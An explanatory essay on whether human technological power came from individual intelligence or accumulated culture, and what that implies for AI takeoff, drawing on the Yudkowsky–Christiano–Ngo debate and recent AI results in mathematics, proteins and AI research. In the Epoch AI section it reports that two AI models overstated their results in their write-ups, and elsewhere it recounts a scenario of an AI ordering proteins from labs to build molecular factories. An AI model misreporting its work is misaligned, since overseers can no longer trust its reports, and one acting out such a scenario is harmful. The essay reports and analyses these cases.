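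The first practical steam engine pumped water out of a British mine in 1712, more than 11,000 years after farming began. Many societies in those years had farms, cities, metals and writing, and no known change in human brains would explain why engines came when they did.

James Watt's steam engine depended on other people's metalworking as well as his own insight. In 1769 he patented a design that used far less fuel than earlier engines because it cooled the steam in a separate chamber. He could not build it well at full size, because nobody could make a large cylinder accurate enough to keep steam from leaking past the piston. In 1775 the ironmaster John Wilkinson solved the problem with a machine developed for boring cannon.

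After that, engines spread much faster than genes could. Japan had no public railway in 1870 and was building its own locomotives by the 1890s. The Japanese evidently had the intelligence to build engines before they had the designs, much as Amundsen had the intelligence to hunt seals before the Netsilik showed him how.

Engines are weaker evidence than farms about what advanced technology requires besides intelligence. Farming arose independently many times, so we can look for what the cases have in common. Steam power took off once, in Britain, and spread before any other society could develop it independently. Historians have proposed coal, high wages, scientific culture and political institutions as causes, but with only one case it is hard to tell which mattered.

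A defender of the minimum-intelligence argument could also reply that more intelligent people would have built engines sooner. Humans may have been only just intelligent enough to build them, and so needed 11,000 years after the first farms. The dates of the first farms and the first engine cannot rule this out, because all the societies we can compare have people with much the same brains. The dates do show that technology can go from stone sickles to steam engines while human intelligence stays about the same.

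## Artificial intelligence: what the human case is taken to show

People developed farming and engines without any known change in their brains, but the much earlier evolution from apes to humans did involve changes in the brain. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about what that earlier change implies for machines. If slightly better brains took hominins from stick tools to spacecraft, slightly better software might cause an equally sudden jump in what machines can do. But if people owe most of their power to accumulated knowledge, better software alone might achieve much less.

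### A modest change in brains and a vast change in power

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any person could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, in an "intelligence explosion". In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked how strong this feedback would be, using the example of a nuclear reactor in which each neutron leads, on average, to k new ones. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and keeps growing if k is above 1. The first reactor, in 1942, had a k of only 1.0006, but its neutron count still doubled every two minutes. A machine that improves itself would likewise stall or take off, depending on whether each improvement makes possible at least one more of the same size.

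Yudkowsky's evidence comes from hominin evolution. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how they work, because size alone can evolve quickly. Hominins did not need brains a hundred times larger, or ten times as many years for each new gain, as we might expect if every increase in intelligence were far harder than the last. Natural selection produced these gains through random mutations, without foresight. Researchers who redesign software deliberately could presumably go faster, and a machine could work on its own design, which people have never been able to do with their brains.

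Yudkowsky also argues from the growth of the brain, which uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy in humans. If hominins had already been as clever as was useful, more efficient brains could have shrunk to save food. Their brains grew instead, so he infers that better organisation made extra brain tissue more valuable. But a growing store of knowledge would have had the same effect, so the growth fits the cultural account just as well.

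Yudkowsky recognises that it is hard to divide the credit for human achievements. People have landed on the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but there are far more people, and they have language and writing. Any credit we give to writing for the landing can't also go to individual brains. And if accumulating knowledge is a threshold that a species crosses only once, cleverer machines would not get the same gain again.

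Yudkowsky answers that people may be barely over that threshold, because they pass on skills slowly and badly. Thousands of copies of Einstein that could transfer skills directly to one another might accumulate knowledge far better. He also raises the obvious objection that going from no sharing to a little may matter more than going from a little to perfect sharing. The printing press is some evidence against this objection, since it improved sharing long after people had speech and writing, and the industrial revolution followed.

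Evidence from other animals suggests that a small lead in intelligence does not usually bring dominance. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on a discussion site, points out that leopards still kill chimpanzees, which are presumably cleverer. People seem to have crossed some divide that chimpanzees have not, but this one example can't settle whether another such divide lies above us.

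### Whether evolution was selecting for technology

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepts that the human jump was abrupt but denies that AI need repeat it. Richard Ngo, in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, quotes the argument at length. It has four steps:

1. A chimpanzee's survival depends little on inventing things or passing on knowledge, so natural selection did little to improve those abilities.
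2. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at them may therefore have gone unused for a long time.
3. When hominins' way of life changed and these abilities began to pay, natural selection improved them quickly.
4. AI developers try to make every system as useful as they can, so they should find such changes early, and usefulness should rise smoothly.

Smooth progress could still be very fast. In Christiano's version of a gradual transition, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent in the 2010s. Ngo notes that even growth at that rate is much faster than any mainstream forecast.

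Debating the argument with Christiano in 2021, Yudkowsky said that natural selection shaped human brains for chipping handaxes and outwitting other people, but the same brains could also build nuclear reactors. He concluded that a fairly small set of changes can open up many fields at once, including ones natural selection was not favouring. He also argued that smooth progress in design need not bring smooth results, since a reactor's chain reaction dies down when k, the neutron multiplication factor, is 0.999 but keeps growing when k is 1.001.

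This shows that a sudden jump is possible, but the human record is a poor example of one. People's ability to change the world jumped long after their brains changed, as knowledge built up.

### Ngo's doubts about the reply

Ngo thinks Christiano's argument depends on two claims. The first is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and the second is that AI developers will keep finding every simple and powerful change to their systems. Ngo gave the first a 50 per cent chance of being true and the second 30 per cent, but called these figures very rough.

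The claim about animals depends on why chimpanzees have so little culture. Ngo considered three explanations and estimated the chance that each was the most important:

| Explanation | Ngo's estimate | What it suggests about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture is not very useful until a species is already good at thinking and dealing with others | 40 per cent | Abilities could rise abruptly once systems pass a similar point |
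| Culture would have been useful, but natural selection did not favour it directly | 45 per cent | Christiano is right that the human jump need not recur |
| Cultural skills are too complex for a species with chimpanzee-level abilities to evolve | 15 per cent | Abilities could rise abruptly once the groundwork is in place |

Ngo supports the first explanation with research on copying errors. If each learner has a 90 per cent chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about 10 learners before someone gets it wrong. At 95 per cent it passes through about 20. A small gain in accuracy can therefore make culture much more useful.

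The argument for the second is that language and teaching need at least two individuals, and a teacher may get little in return. Ngo doubts that this was a major obstacle, because chimpanzees and other animals already help each other in ways that probably began among relatives. But Ngo thinks a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could plausibly give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

Ngo also imagines breeders who always choose the monkeys that have made the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Christiano would expect their progress to be much smoother than that of hominins, whereas Ngo leaned slightly towards expecting another abrupt jump. As with the dolphins with hands, nobody can run the experiment to test these predictions.

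Ngo's doubts about AI developers are easier to check against history. Researchers dismissed neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading systems, for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in their book *Perceptrons*. Developers also rely on a training program to adjust a network's details, and nobody fully understands the result. If developers train systems on whatever is easiest to measure, other important abilities may appear as a side effect, much as they did in hominins.

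One reader replied that developers' skill matters less than their goal. Even clumsy developers would make fairly steady progress if they judged every system by its usefulness. Ngo also acknowledged that people can fill in for whatever an AI system does badly, so a system can be useful while it is only half-competent, a stage at which a wild animal would usually die.

By 2021 Ngo was defending a more specific version of Christiano's argument, in which people differ from chimpanzees in having larger brains, a few changes in attention and motivation that make them learn from others, and a rich culture to learn from. AI systems learn from human culture from the start, so gaining access to it can't give later systems a sudden boost.

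### Intelligence as one tool among many

The philosopher Magnus Vinding doubts that individual intelligence explains human power. In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, he distinguishes cognitive ability from the ability to achieve goals. A brilliant head without arms or legs, for example, could not escape a lion. He argues that a brain able to acquire culture was necessary for people to dominate other animals, but that they also needed upright walking, skilled hands and vocal cords to build up tools.

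Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, applies this to AI forecasts. Symbolic language and cumulative technology separate us from chimpanzees, and in both cases humans went from having none to having some. Vinding argues that this can happen only once, so machines could extend our science and tools but could not repeat the step from no science to science. People who overlook this will expect too much from a single clever machine and pay too little attention to culture and institutions.

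The step to cumulative technology can't recur, but most of the gains may still come after it. Steam engines, for example, came after that step and greatly increased what people could do. Vinding's argument is stronger as a claim about who makes such gains. Watt needed Wilkinson's boring machine for his engine, and by the same reasoning an AI system would need suppliers, factories and power stations.

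Vinding also uses chess ratings to question how far machines can surpass people. A beginner scores around 300 and the best human player ever reached 2882, while estimates put the best possible player at about 3600. The gap between a beginner and the best human is more than three times the gap between the best human and perfect play. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a small, closed game, and nobody knows of a similar ceiling in engineering or biology.

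### Limits that machines escape

Even if people owe their success to knowledge accumulated over generations, AI might not have to accumulate it as slowly. The strongest argument for this is that human culture is slow because of human bodies. Whatever people have not taught is lost when they die. The energy a brain needs, and perhaps the difficulty of birth, limit its size. An expert takes 20 to 30 years to train, as one reader of the chimpanzee post noted, and nobody can read more than a tiny fraction of what others have written.

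AI systems avoid most of these limits. They start from a huge amount of human writing, and developers can run them on more computers and put thousands of copies of a trained system into use within minutes. Computer files can also be copied perfectly, so AI systems can avoid the copying errors that held back culture in the simulation by Muthukrishna and colleagues. In Henrich's model of Tasmania, a skill that learners copy perfectly never declines, however few learners there are.

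Perfect copying also has a disadvantage, because copies with identical habits would never do better than their teacher. A thousand copies of one system may share the same blind spots, unlike separate camps of hunter-gatherers. Developers can reduce this problem by giving copies different instructions or training different systems.

Written knowledge also leaves things out, such as the physical skill that stone toolmakers gain only through long practice. AI systems depend on what people have already discovered. Another reader of the post doubted that someone with today's training methods in 1950, but no internet to train on, could have produced much. To go beyond human knowledge, AI systems have to do their own research.

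### Where a computer can check the answer

Recent AI systems come closer than any animal to providing a test of what limits technological progress. Between 2025 and 2026 their abilities rose quickly, while laboratories, factories and government agencies changed much less. The fields that sped up most are therefore likely to be those where intelligence, or the amount of thinking available, had limited progress.

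Mathematics and software suit AI because a computer can check much of the work. A program can verify each line of a formal proof and run tests on software. An AI system can try thousands of ideas and discard the failures without waiting for anything to grow, cool or be delivered. In 2021 Yudkowsky was comfortable with the idea that AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, long before it could design molecular machines. A proof found with AI followed in November 2026.

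Mathematicians had worked on the hypothesis since 1859 and had a growing body of theory to draw on, but time and accumulated knowledge were not enough to prove it until AI added more thinking. The proof can't show whether better thinking or simply more of it made the difference, because AI supplies both.

Progress in biology has been slower. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) attributes this to the field's dependence on real laboratory work. The ability reported in the title also shows that the divide between thinking and laboratory work is not fixed.

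### Proteins designed by a general-purpose model

OpenAI's protein designs of November 2026 are an example of an AI system's ideas being tested in the laboratory. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes general-purpose models that design proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job that researchers usually give to specialised biology programs. In one experiment, GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and designed small proteins to attach to them. A specialised program then supplied the amino-acid sequences, the chains of building blocks that fold into those shapes, and chose which candidates to test.

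The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that 35 of the 322 protein designs tested in the laboratory (10.9 per cent) attached to their target, with at least one success for each target. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, reported 19 per cent, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from separate studies.

A lower success rate mainly means more tests. If every design has an independent 10.9 per cent chance of working, testing 20 designs gives about a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. At 19 per cent, 11 designs are enough. The general-purpose model would need roughly twice as much laboratory work for the same chance of success, which is a modest handicap when one laboratory can test hundreds of designs.

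In a second experiment, the models changed parts of existing proteins, which is probably easier than designing new ones. Of 182 redesigned nanobodies (small relatives of antibodies), 128 attached to their target. Of 272 antibody-drug fragments given new sequences, 179 still attached. OpenAI's newest internal model also beat RFdiffusion on a computer benchmark, scoring 43.7 per cent to RFdiffusion's 27.8, but nobody has yet confirmed that result in the laboratory.

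The models had no hands, but the protein company Onava helped OpenAI run the experiments. In this respect AI is in a much better position than a dolphin, which can't get people to run experiments for it. The laboratory still had to separate the 35 designs that worked from the 287 that didn't. Attaching to a target is only an early step towards a medicine, and later steps involve tests in cells, animals and patients.

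In 2013 Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that would email DNA sequences to commercial laboratories and use the resulting proteins to build molecular factories. Some laboratories were already returning results within 72 hours. Today's systems can do a simple version of the first step, with help. The later steps would require proteins that do far more than bind to another molecule, and nine in ten of GPT-6.2's designs failed to do even that. But Yudkowsky had a much more intelligent system in mind, so these results don't show that his scenario is impossible.

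### Inventing a way to train AI

The research group Epoch AI asked AI models to discover a new method for training AI, a task whose experiments need no laboratory (Owen and Bye 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared the models' results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a system teaches itself from its past mistakes. The models had never seen the human paper, but they could run experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computer time.

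The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, according to Owen's full report of the same title (2026), and both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not match the human method. They already had information about that method, so their scores are weaker evidence about invention.

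A lack of hands can't explain the shortfall, because all the work took place on computers. The models may have chosen poor ideas or had too little computer time to test enough ideas. Epoch AI also set a high standard by choosing a method that had already succeeded, and many human teams with the same budget would probably have failed to find one as good. The result covers only one invention, so AI might do much better or worse on others.

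AI can still speed up research that it can't do alone. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR found that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase, and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

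These findings are compatible with Epoch AI's, because an assistant can double a researcher's speed without being able to replace the researcher. The *Technical primer* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that AI agents write code, fix research systems and run experiments. On some projects they also propose ideas, but people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

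### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

The case for a physical bottleneck is partly arithmetic. Suppose a project takes four months of thinking and eight months of laboratory work. If AI reduced the thinking time to zero, the project would still take eight months, which is only 1.5 times as fast. To do better, AI has to shorten the laboratory work by choosing more informative experiments or replacing some with calculations. If better choices made half the experiments unnecessary, the project would take four months, which is three times as fast as the original.

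Much of the disagreement is about how far thinking can replace experiments. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that more thinking can't remove the other limits. A million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of computer hardware and energy, and getting more of those means expanding the whole economy. Vinding also points out that economic growth has slowed since the 1960s even though computers have overtaken people at more and more tasks. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of those computers did narrow jobs such as arithmetic, and people still had to do the research.

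Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent system would look for ways around such limits. It could improve its own software first, then rent existing computers, and only then build new ones. METR's findings give this some support, since the research it studied sped up without a new generation of factories. But AI research mostly needs computers, and a system that is good at improving software might be much slower at improving batteries or drugs.

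Institutions can cause delays too. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky said that researchers could already design a vaccine in a day, and that most of the remaining time was spent on bureaucracy. Designing it in an hour would therefore save almost no time. Some of the delay is time spent in trials waiting to see whether people fall ill, and a more intelligent designer could not make infections develop faster.

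Robots might take over the physical work that AI now relies on people to do. Factory robots repeat fixed movements very precisely, but a laboratory assistant also has to handle unfamiliar objects, judge by touch and recover from a slip. People have written a vast amount about mathematics and programming, but hardly anyone has written down how hard each finger presses on a test tube, so robots have to learn this from demonstrations, simulations or their own attempts. Practising with real objects takes time. A robot as skilled as a good technician would let a laboratory run all night, but it would not make the cells in an experiment grow faster.
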